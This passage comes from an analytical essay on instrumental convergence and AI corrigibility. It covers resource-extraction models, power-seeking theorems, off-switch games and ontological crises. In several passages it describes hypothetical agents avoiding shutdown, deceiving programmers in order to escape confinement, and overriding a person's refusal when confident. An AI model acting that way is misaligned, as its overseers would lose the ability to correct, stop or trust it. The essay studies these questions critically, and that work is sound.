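| 0.1 | burn all of h | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | burn two bits of h and one of a | X X 1 1 | X 1 1 1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | burn two bits of a and spend one flip on h | 1 1 1 1 | X X 1 0 | 9 | 8 |

When h has a weight of 0, the agent is indifferent to it. Theorem 2 applies because burning h lets the agent score 4 in region a, where it could otherwise score only 2.

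With a weight of 0.1, the agent values the 1s in h, the people's region, but the whole region can't be worth more than 0.4. Since 4 is greater than 2 + 0.4, Theorem 3 still guarantees that the agent takes resources from h. The best plan is to burn all of h, just as it would be if the agent gave the region no value.

With a weight of 0.6, h could be worth up to 2.4. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because 4 is less than 2 + 2.4. But the best plan still burns the 0 in h, which was worth nothing to the agent, and one of the 1s. That plan scores 4.2, while leaving h alone scores 3.8. So the agent may interfere even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

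Once the weight is above 1, the agent stops burning h and instead spends energy to change its 0 to a 1, even if the people there wanted that bit to be 0. Leaving h unchanged is among the best plans only when the weight is exactly 1, and even then it ties with burning two of its bits or changing the 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that this agent either uses up a region or reshapes it to suit its own values. An objective would have to include more than a weight on the region to give people what they want there.

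### What the argument assumes about the agent

The model's agent maximizes a single score. Omohundro argues that advanced systems would come to do this even if nobody designed them to, because other ways of choosing can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without being better off by their own standards. Rivals could also exploit these preferences for money. A system that can modify itself would therefore have reason to remove such preferences.

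Bostrom is less sure than Omohundro that agents will become consistent. He points out that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them, and that fixing them takes effort. Even if agents do become consistent, they can value many things at once, so Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect one that values only paperclips.

An agent could also stop looking for better plans once it has found one that is good enough. In the Bit Universe, an agent that had no interest in h and accepted any score of at least 2 could leave h alone, but it could equally well burn h. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that such an agent would be safe, because it could meet its threshold by building another powerful agent that does maximize.

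Premise 2 also assumes that the agent considers plans that involve people. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it. A program that searches only through legal chess moves will never find a move that protects its power supply, however much computing power it has. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro defines his systems as ones that act in the world, and his chess robot can predict what happens if someone unplugs it. The objection therefore limits which machines the argument covers, but it wouldn't exclude an agent that could run mines and factories, because such an agent would have to plan around workers, suppliers and power cuts.

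The model also assumes the agent is more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that it can't show when a real agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way. They still think a powerful system that only approximates maximization would very likely strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

### What the argument assumes about the world

Regions in the model affect each other only through the resources the agent holds. This helps Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference to a region, but they acknowledge that it is not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. It also means that people in h can't interfere with the agent's work in a. The Bit Universe therefore has no obstacles, and the paper's theorems support only the claim that the agent would treat people as material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that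 the agent's "death" could be represented by adding a state in which it loses all its useful actions, but they call this kind of fix ad hoc.

Because the regions are separate, ruining h also never damages production in a. Suppose instead that people in h maintain the agent's tools, so that it can flip bits in a only while h still has at least two 1s. An agent that gives h no weight would then flip two bits in h and one in a, and finish with a score of 3. The final state is X X 1 1 in h and X 1 1 1 in a, the same as for the agent in the table that gives h a weight of 0.6. Someone who saw only this result couldn't tell whether the agent valued what was left of h or merely needed it. The difference matters after the last flip, when an agent that only needed h has no further reason to preserve it.

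Extraction also has to use few resources. If the agent needed two units of energy to break into h, it would have to burn two bits of a first. It could then burn all of h and flip the two bits left in a, for a score of 2, which is no better than leaving h alone. In practice, people can make extraction harder with locks, laws and armies, or by noticing early that something is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes this condition in its summary of the model in *New paper*, writing that agents will nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them.

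How easily an agent can extract resources depends mostly on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. In 2003, Bostrom considered it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rivals. In 2012, he wrote that agents without the technology to expand easily may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, as may agents competing with others of similar power. He added that nobody yet fully understands how the possible presence of powerful rivals would change the reasons he describes.

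### Trade and abundance

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to two critics who think that even a powerful agent would do better by cooperating. Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Hall made a similar case in 2007, based on the gains from trade and comparative advantage.

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. A paperclip maximizer that made wire ten times faster than people could still gain by buying wire from them and spending its own time on something where its advantage was even larger. But the principle only shows that trade can be better than having no dealings at all, not that it is better than theft.

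Suppose a town sells the agent enough wire each year for 100 paperclips in return for materials worth 30 paperclips, so the agent gains 70 a year from trade. If it seized the town's land and ran the wire works with its own machines, it might make 500 a year. Trade is better as long as the agent needs the townspeople to run the works or expects to lose a fight with them. Otherwise, trade is worse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser's view is reasonable while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They expect a machine with a decisive advantage over humanity to choose whichever option gains it more.

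Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that calculates digits of pi. Its best plan could be to promote human welfare while it expected that to produce the most digits, but it would change its behaviour as soon as it expected more digits from destroying people than from cooperating with them. Its good behaviour until then would be weak evidence about what it would do afterwards, just as the two surviving bits in h were.

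The other objection is that the universe has so many resources that a powerful agent would not need to bother with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute this view to Tipler, and reply that having more energy elsewhere is no reason to leave any behind. An agent with solar panels in the asteroid belt would still gain by taking the Earth's resources too, unless taking them used up more resources than it yielded. They think this is unlikely because humans have so readily extracted a surplus from the Earth.

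Rough figures suggest that people's bodies would be a small part of what a paperclip maximizer gained by taking over land. A square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores roughly 10⁸ joules, so burning all of that matter would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. The agent would probably be more interested in the land than in using people's atoms, the possibility Yudkowsky emphasizes, and people would be obstacles because they live on that land.

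Spare resources can protect people if the objective has a maximum score. Suppose the Bit Universe had a third region with four more bits that the agent also gave no weight. The agent could burn those bits, turn all of a into 1s and reach its maximum score of 4 without touching h. Theorem 2 would no longer apply, because burning h as well couldn't raise the score. The agent would be indifferent between burning h and leaving it alone.

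A paperclip maximizer can keep increasing its number of paperclips until it runs out of matter. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources. It could never be completely certain that it had made 32 that met the specification, so checking again could always raise its expected score slightly. This argument assumes that the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action has a higher expected score. With a small penalty for each new resource, the agent would stop checking once the expected gain fell below the penalty.

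### What the maximizer would have to know about people

A paperclip maximizer could hardly succeed if it saw people only as metal and energy, as it is sometimes described, because it may need to persuade or deceive them. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, a superintelligence confined to one computer and able to communicate only by text might still escape by persuading its handlers to release it. In an Econlib summary of the argument, the maximizer convinces its programmers that it is friendly and hides its real thoughts from them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such systems would have reason to detect deception and guard against manipulation by others.

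To predict what people would do and deceive them, a paperclip maximizer would have to register them as distinct from other objects and represent their beliefs, fears and loyalties. Those features would also be decision-relevant, since the best lie to tell depends on what the listener already suspects. People would therefore be meaningful to the agent in three of the four senses, though it wouldn't value them for their own sake. The paperclip maximizer argument doesn't support the claim that an agent whose objective leaves out people would fail to register them.

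How much the agent needs to know about people depends on what it is doing and how powerful it is. It can take over undefended land while knowing little about the people who live there, but getting past a suspicious engineer who can switch it off requires knowing a lot about her. If the agent became so powerful that nobody could affect its plans, the engineer's suspicions would no longer change what it should do. Knowing about them would then have no value to the agent, just as seeing someone in the corridor had no value to the delivery machine that could push past people.

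## How many objectives lead an agent to treat people that way?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that a wide range of objectives would give an agent reason to take people's land or stop them from switching it off. If only a few odd objectives did, the paperclip argument would be little cause for concern, since nobody plans to build a paperclip maximizer. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of Bostrom's claim. They fixed what an agent can do in its environment, left its objective open, and worked out which actions are best under most objectives.

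### One place or two

Suppose the delivery machine comes to a junction with one-way doors. If it turns left, it enters a storage bay and stays there. If it turns right, it enters a hall from which it can go to either the pharmacy or the laundry, and it stays in whichever one it chooses. Its score depends only on where it ends up.

An outsider who has the floor plan but doesn't know the objective could treat each place's score as a random number between 0 and 1. Turning left is then best only if the bay has the highest of the three scores, which happens one time in three, and turning right is best the other two times.

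The same answer comes from taking one set of scores, such as 3, 2 and 1, and assigning them to the three places in every possible order:

| Bay | Pharmacy | Laundry | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

There are infinitely many objectives and no single obvious way to count them, so Turner and colleagues define "most objectives" by reassigning scores in this way. They take any objective and list every way of reassigning its scores among the situations. They call an action best for most objectives if, in every such list, at least as many objectives favour it as favour the alternative. The two counts can be equal, as when all three places have the same score and no objective in the list favours either turn.

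The theorem also requires a symmetry in the environment. It must be possible to swap some situations in pairs, leaving the rest alone, so that everything the machine could do after turning left becomes something it could do after turning right. At the junction, swapping the bay with the pharmacy is enough, because the right branch contains a copy of the left branch plus the laundry.

The proof uses the same swap. If turning left is better under some objective, exchanging the scores of the bay and the pharmacy produces an objective under which turning right is better. Each objective that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so the objectives that favour left cannot be the majority. The proof does not depend on what anyone does in the pharmacy.

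If an agent gives less weight to later rewards, the copy also has to match in timing, so the swap would fail if the pharmacy were much further away than the bay. If the agent instead maximizes its average reward over the long run, only the places where it can end up matter, so many more environments meet the condition.

### Power and the off switch

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of objectives:

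POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here s is the situation, V*(s) is the best total reward the agent can get from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. E is the average over objectives, γ sets the weight of later rewards, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. With random scores between 0 and 1, the bay has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 2/3. If the hospital told the machine its task only after it had turned, the machine could expect those same scores on each side, so it would have reason to turn toward the hall before it knew its task.

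The bay could also stand for being switched off, a state the machine can never leave. If the machine could end up in 999 other places, being switched off is best under only one random objective in a thousand. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when moving left means death and moving right leaves thousands of possible futures open. They keep the game's rules but drop its points, and consider many possible objectives instead. Moving right tends to be best across these objectives, even though few of them resemble the real score.

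The same reasoning applies to any single place where an agent might stay for good. A robot with a random objective would also tend not to park forever on one particular floor tile, though it might well drive across that tile. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so the robot can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

Seeking power is not always best, either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking more power is the worse choice under most objectives. Power is an average across objectives, so a state that is much better for a few of them can offer more power even if it is worse for most.

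The theorems cover agents that choose perfectly in an environment they can fully observe, with a finite number of situations. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjecture that agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower anyone else. The theorems therefore show how many objectives favour keeping options open, and a further argument is needed to establish how many lead an agent to treat people as material or obstacles.

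### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that the connection is strong. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, and models them as random. In this model, every possible world has the same expected desirability, and its actual desirability is equally likely to be above or below that level by any given amount. Learning how desirable some worlds are gives no information about the others.

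Under these assumptions, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. A plan to seize a power station is as likely to be worse than a plan to dance the Macarena as better. At the junction, too, "go to the bay" is better than "go to the pharmacy" half the time. The best plan still begins with a right turn two times in three, because two of the three plans begin that way.

Gallow still finds three biases. If the scores follow a bell curve, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected score of an act with uncertain results is an average over many possible worlds, so it is usually near the middle and less often the highest. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

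In many decisions, the agent is also more likely to preserve its current desires. Suppose reprogramming would make the machine always choose the laundry. If the laundry was already its best option, reprogramming changes nothing, and otherwise it leads to a worse choice. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this item on Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

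The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, and it can be very strong. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With 100 prizes, 99 of the 100 plans that end in a prize begin with waiting, so a random agent will almost certainly wait. Turner and colleagues found the same effect.

Gallow questions whether a bias towards having more choices endangers anyone. He describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so a random agent is likely to play. The bias is therefore not a bias towards survival. It may not be a bias towards removing people either, because other agents keep forcing decisions on an agent, and a world without them might involve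 fewer choices.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. For a single decision among n acts, he proves that the agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. With three acts, the minimum is 25%, whether the act is harmful or harmless.

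The best reply appears in a reader's comment on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. The reader argued that we should ask whether the best plan usually contains a step such as improving technology, rather than compare two complete plans. The reader imagined an agent that changes the world by making small edits to a list of numbers. Suppose each edit changes a number by 0.01, but the agent can spend one step improving its technology, after which each edit changes a number by 0.1. In ten steps, it can move a number by 0.1 without the technology and by 0.9 with it. Improving the technology first is better whether the objective is to make the number as high or as low as possible.

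Gallow answered that two opposing biases apply in such cases. More plans follow from the powerful first step, but their results are less predictable, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader replied that one could make the example fully predictable and keep the number of available actions the same, so that neither bias applied.

If every complete history has its own independent random score, and equally many histories follow from each first step, then each first step is equally likely to be best, however good the technology. Improving technology helps most objectives only if similar outcomes tend to have similar scores, so that an agent that can reach further can usually reach something better. Most objectives that people would recognize as goals have this property. If the goal is to make paperclips, for example, a world with 1,001 paperclips scores almost the same as a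 world with 1,000. So the conclusion applies to objectives of a familiar kind, and it no longer follows from complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Gallow's model requires the scores of different worlds to be independent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, requires only that no outcome is favored over another in advance, that every pattern of scores is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

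If one situation offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If it extends the range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power could have this effect by raising the chance of success at whatever the agent tries, though Tarsney admits that this is quite an idealization. Survival also fits the pattern, because an agent that stays in existence can usually do nothing and get the outcome its destruction would have led to, and it can do other things as well.

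Gallow objects that, under some definitions of power, saying that power is useful is as true and uninteresting as saying that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain a more powerful position.

But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose the box could end up in any of ten wards and the machine can have one of two tools. The first lets the machine rule out one ward and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one ward to 3 in 12 and leaves 1 in 12 for each of the others.

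| Objective | Expected score if it rules out a ward | Expected score if it favours a ward |
|---|---|---|
| One ward scores 0, the other nine score 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One ward scores 1, the other nine score 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if it finds most of them nearly as bad as possible. An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad ward, while a hard-to-please agent wants to reach the one good ward. We can't say which tool gives the machine more power unless we know which kind of agent it is.

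A defender of instrumental convergence can add the assumption that the ten scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Favouring a ward is then better about 89% of the time. A little information about objectives is therefore enough for a confident prediction in this case, but it is information about final goals, which the thesis was supposed not to need.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better under any objective, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about agents with a good chance of getting close to absolute power. The thesis predicts much less about an agent among strong rivals, because seeking power is risky and rules out things the agent might want, such as a quiet life.

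Even absolute power need not leave anyone else worse off. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. The friends become obstacles to each other only if they want different toppings and won't give way.

### From useful to catastrophic

Arguments for AI catastrophe need much more than the claim that power is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

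- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments require an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and raising the probability of achieving it is only one candidate.

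Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender could reply that Thorstad's objective already includes other people. As the Bit Universe showed, an agent that gives people only a little weight may still strip their region of resources if it gains enough elsewhere. The disagreement is then about whether real agents would give people enough weight.

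Thorstad thinks learning could supply it, and that counting reassigned scores is a poor guide to what learning produces. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an objective that favours robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, far more of the reassigned objectives would favour a crime, yet he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

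This seems to be the strongest objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good objective. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the count of objectives doesn't support it. Tarsney replies that, given the stakes, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so the worry doesn't depend on what most objectives favour.

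As evidence about learning, Thorstad reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model can recognize the harm, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own.

He also objects that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong thing. An agent's reasons to avoid shutdown help explain why people couldn't easily stop it if it were already pursuing something catastrophic, but not why it would pursue something catastrophic in the first place. An agent could, for example, want to stay switched on so that it can keep saving whales.

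Thorstad also argues that the same counting can favour shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most objectives favour going there. In the junction example, the designers could paint 98 parking spots on the floor of the storage bay. If each spot has its own random score, turning left is now best 98 times in 100.

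It is hard to believe that painting parking spots could make a dangerous machine safe. Presumably the machine would treat the spots as much the same. If it does, Thorstad argues, we can no longer infer much from the number of states about how often shutdown is best.

One could reply by counting only differences that affect the score under objectives a machine might really have. People mostly give machines objectives about boxes, patients and money, which rarely distinguish one parking spot from another. The 98 spots would count as roughly one, and turning right would again be best about two times in three. The counting argument would then work, but only with an assumption about which objectives are realistic.

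### Important under most objectives

The theorem suggests a position between the view that things matter only relative to a particular goal and the view that some things matter whatever anyone's goals are. The hall at the junction matters under most of the objectives the machine might have because of the floor plan, so an outsider can predict its importance without knowing the objective. In this respect the hall resembles a natural latent, which different agents share because of how their environment is built.

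But the hall's value still depends on the machine's objective. If every place had the same score, the machine would gain nothing by turning right. Tarsney has to exclude agents like this by assumption, because they would have no reason to want power. The hall is also useless to a machine whose objective gives the bay the highest score.

Likewise, energy can affect an agent's decisions under a very wide range of objectives, but only a few of those objectives make it valuable for its own sake. Under the rest, it is worth nothing once the agent has no further use for it.

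People can matter under many objectives because of what they control. If most of the places a machine could go are beyond the ward door, a nurse who can open it is a resource under most objectives. A technician who can switch the machine off before it gets there is an obstacle under most objectives, but he is also a resource if nobody else can repair its wheels. An outsider who didn't know the machine's objective could still predict that both people will probably affect what it should do.

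Counting objectives doesn't support the same prediction about people's welfare. Suppose the machine can pass the nurse safely or run into her, and its choice affects nothing else. For every objective that scores her safety above her injury, there is another with the two scores swapped, so running into her is better for half of these objectives. Hospitals don't choose objectives at random, and hardly anyone would write one that rewards hurting a nurse. It would be much easier to leave her out of the objective by mistake.

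## Can an objective make people count for their own sake?

Designers who want the nurse to matter could have the machine learn from her what it should be trying to achieve, include her welfare in its score, or add a rule that forbids it to do certain things to her whatever the score. She would then be a source of evidence about the objective, someone whose welfare counts, or someone with claims on how she is treated. The words "resource" and "obstacle" don't fully describe any of these roles.

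Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, usually without anyone doing wrong.

Philosophers disagree about when using someone becomes merely using them. On Parfit's rough definition, merely using a person means regarding her as a tool, ignoring her well-being and moral claims, and being willing to treat her in whatever way best serves one's aims. A paperclip maximizer fits this definition even while it trades politely. So does a gangster who sees a barista only as a way to get coffee, though he does nothing wrong by buying a cup. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, focuses instead on how the agent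 decides. On her reading of Kant, I use you merely as a means unless I make my use of you depend, as a matter of moral principle, on your genuine consent.

People who are only obstacles to an aim may not count as being used for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. Some philosophers say that she hasn't used the spectator, because his presence contributes nothing to her aim. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer that kills its operators to keep them from switching it off doesn't use them, since it would have done just as well if they had never existed. A ban on merely using people would therefore miss the half of the paperclip argument in which people are obstacles. Kant's formula also requires us to treat people as ends, even people we have no use for.

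### Letting someone else decide

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that designers can seldom specify completely and correctly what people want. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines are uncertain at first what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. The formal version is called an assistance game. In the simplest case, a person and a machine share a score, but only the person knows how to calculate it.

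*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the delivery machine reaches a patient's room at night with her medicine. Waking her is worth 10 points if she needs the dose now and −20 if she needs the sleep more. The machine assigns a 60% probability to her needing the dose now. The nurse knows which she needs more and wants what is best for her.

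| Choice | Patient needs the dose (0.6) | Patient needs sleep (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the nurse decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the nurse decide is worth 6 points more than the best the machine could do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad.

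Now suppose the machine is certain that the patient needs the dose. Going in scores 10, and asking a nurse who never makes mistakes also scores 10, so asking gains nothing. If she would wrongly stop the machine one time in ten, asking scores 9 on average, so the machine has a reason to bypass her.

An uncertain machine can tolerate many more mistakes by the nurse. If she decides wrongly with probability e, whichever answer is right, the expected score for asking is 6 − 14e. Asking is better than switching off as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If she decided by tossing a coin, the expected score for asking would be −1. The machine has reason to respect the switch only because her use of it, unlike a power cut, is evidence about what the patient needs.

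A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues that makes the more general point that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

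### Asking and then ignoring the answer

A machine can be confident and wrong. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking raises it to 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

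At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after she says "no". Rob should then think it 84% likely that she really doesn't want the hotel. But booking loses an average of 5 points if she meant the refusal and gains 45 if it was a mistake, so booking still has a positive expected value.

Neth uses the case to distinguish learning from deferring. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected score, gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice. But deferring to her also requires Rob to give up the option of overruling her, and the theorem gives no reason to do that. Neth also argues that the off-switch game brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. Designers turned to it because they couldn't specify people's preferences correctly, but now they have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

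Designers could make the machine less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Even a perfectly rational person isn't enough if the machine knows things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the person knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

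| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should stop it when she has version 1.0, since running unknown code would average −1, and allow it when she has version 2.0. They then average 1 point. They would average 1.75 if the assistant ran code for version 1.0 without asking and waited only with the other kind, so it bypasses her for her own benefit. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision and they would average 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the best assistant defer less, so designers can't assume that more communication always increases deference.

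Assistance games now extend beyond such small examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method of solving them, demonstrated in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that machines can help people without being told what those people's goals are, but it doesn't resolve Neth's worry about a machine that becomes confident enough to overrule them.

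### The nurse or her answer?

The machine at the patient's door would make the same calculation if the 10 and −20 were the hospital's profits and it were consulting an accountant. It would still wait for the answer, and waiting would still be worth 6 points. A machine that defers to someone may therefore care about her, somebody else, or nobody.

Here the machine uses the nurse as a source of evidence. If the patient's chart gave the same information, the machine would have no use for the nurse's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person is the only source of information about the objective. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

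The patient, by contrast, is the person whose good defines the score, so the score would still depend on her if the machine had complete information about her and no need to ask. In an ordinary assistance game, the same person fills both roles, which makes it easy to mistake the machine's interest in her answers for concern about her. The machine values the satisfaction of her preferences for its own sake because of how the score was chosen, and its uncertainty only gives it a reason to consult her.

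Under Kleingeld's test, an agent respects a person's consent only if its action depends on that consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects several members of the ethnic group she is wiping out to dangerous medical experiments. One of them happens to consent because he thinks the results will benefit humanity. The dictator would have used him anyway, so his consent hardly changes how she treats him. Likewise, a machine that would enter the room whatever the patient said isn't respecting her consent, even if she says yes. The uncertain machine does make its action depend on her answer, but only while the answer is informative enough.

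### Scoring how people fare

If the objective scores the patient's welfare directly, then in that sense she counts for her own sake. This doesn't guarantee her much protection. An agent can value a region and still strip it for a large enough gain elsewhere, as the Bit Universe showed, and that gain may even go to other people.

Suppose a surgical machine scores one point for each person who survives, so everyone counts equally. If it kills one healthy patient and uses her organs to save five others, it scores five points instead of one.

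Whether the machine treated the donor merely as a means depends on the definition of that phrase. A post on Philosophy News argues that it should mean denying that a person has final value, and that Kantians have redefined it to mean something like acting on people without their consent. The machine did not deny that the donor had final value. In Kleingeld's view, it still used her merely as a means, because her refusal would not have stopped it. Both sides can agree that her welfare had value in the calculation, but they disagree about whether she also had a claim that the calculation should not override.

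Russell's open questions for his approach include two further problems with scoring people's preferences. One is how to combine different people's preferences. The other is how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. For example, a hospital machine that earned points for satisfied patients might score higher by lowering their expectations.

The machine also has to find out what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes how many sets of values can fit the same behaviour. The blogger and researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *The Pointers Problem*. He values the happiness of people he will never meet, but nothing he does affects them, so his choices can't reveal how much he values it. A machine that learned only from such choices could leave those people out of its score without ever wrongly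 predicting what he does.

### Which part of the model is the person?

An objective that scores people has to identify them in the agent's model of the world, and that model may change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its objective defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, leaving it with an objective about things that are no longer in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists.

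He proposes translating the new model into the old one and keeping the old scores. In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns the corridor has five places.

A computer searched for translations between the two models, in both directions, that made their predictions about movements and observations agree as closely as possible. The best translation matched the two ends with the ends of the old corridor, and the new middle place with each of the two old middle places about half the time. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and everywhere else scored 0, as hoped.

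The result is less satisfactory if the original objective rewarded a place in the middle. If the agent wanted to stand in the second place from the left, for example, the same translation gives the second of the five places a score of 1 and the third a score of about 0.5, even though nobody decided that the third place was half as good.

A machine that replaced a model of patients with a model of cells and chemical reactions might similarly give half a score to someone in a persistent vegetative state, because half of the features its old model used to identify patients were still there. People already disagree about such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Kant's formula covers them. But a translation between the models would settle the question by how well they fit each other, which has no obvious connection with what anyone owes the patient.

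de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for one kind of model, and it takes too much computation for large ones. Defining the objective by what the agent's sensors receive would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that scores readings may gain by manipulating them.

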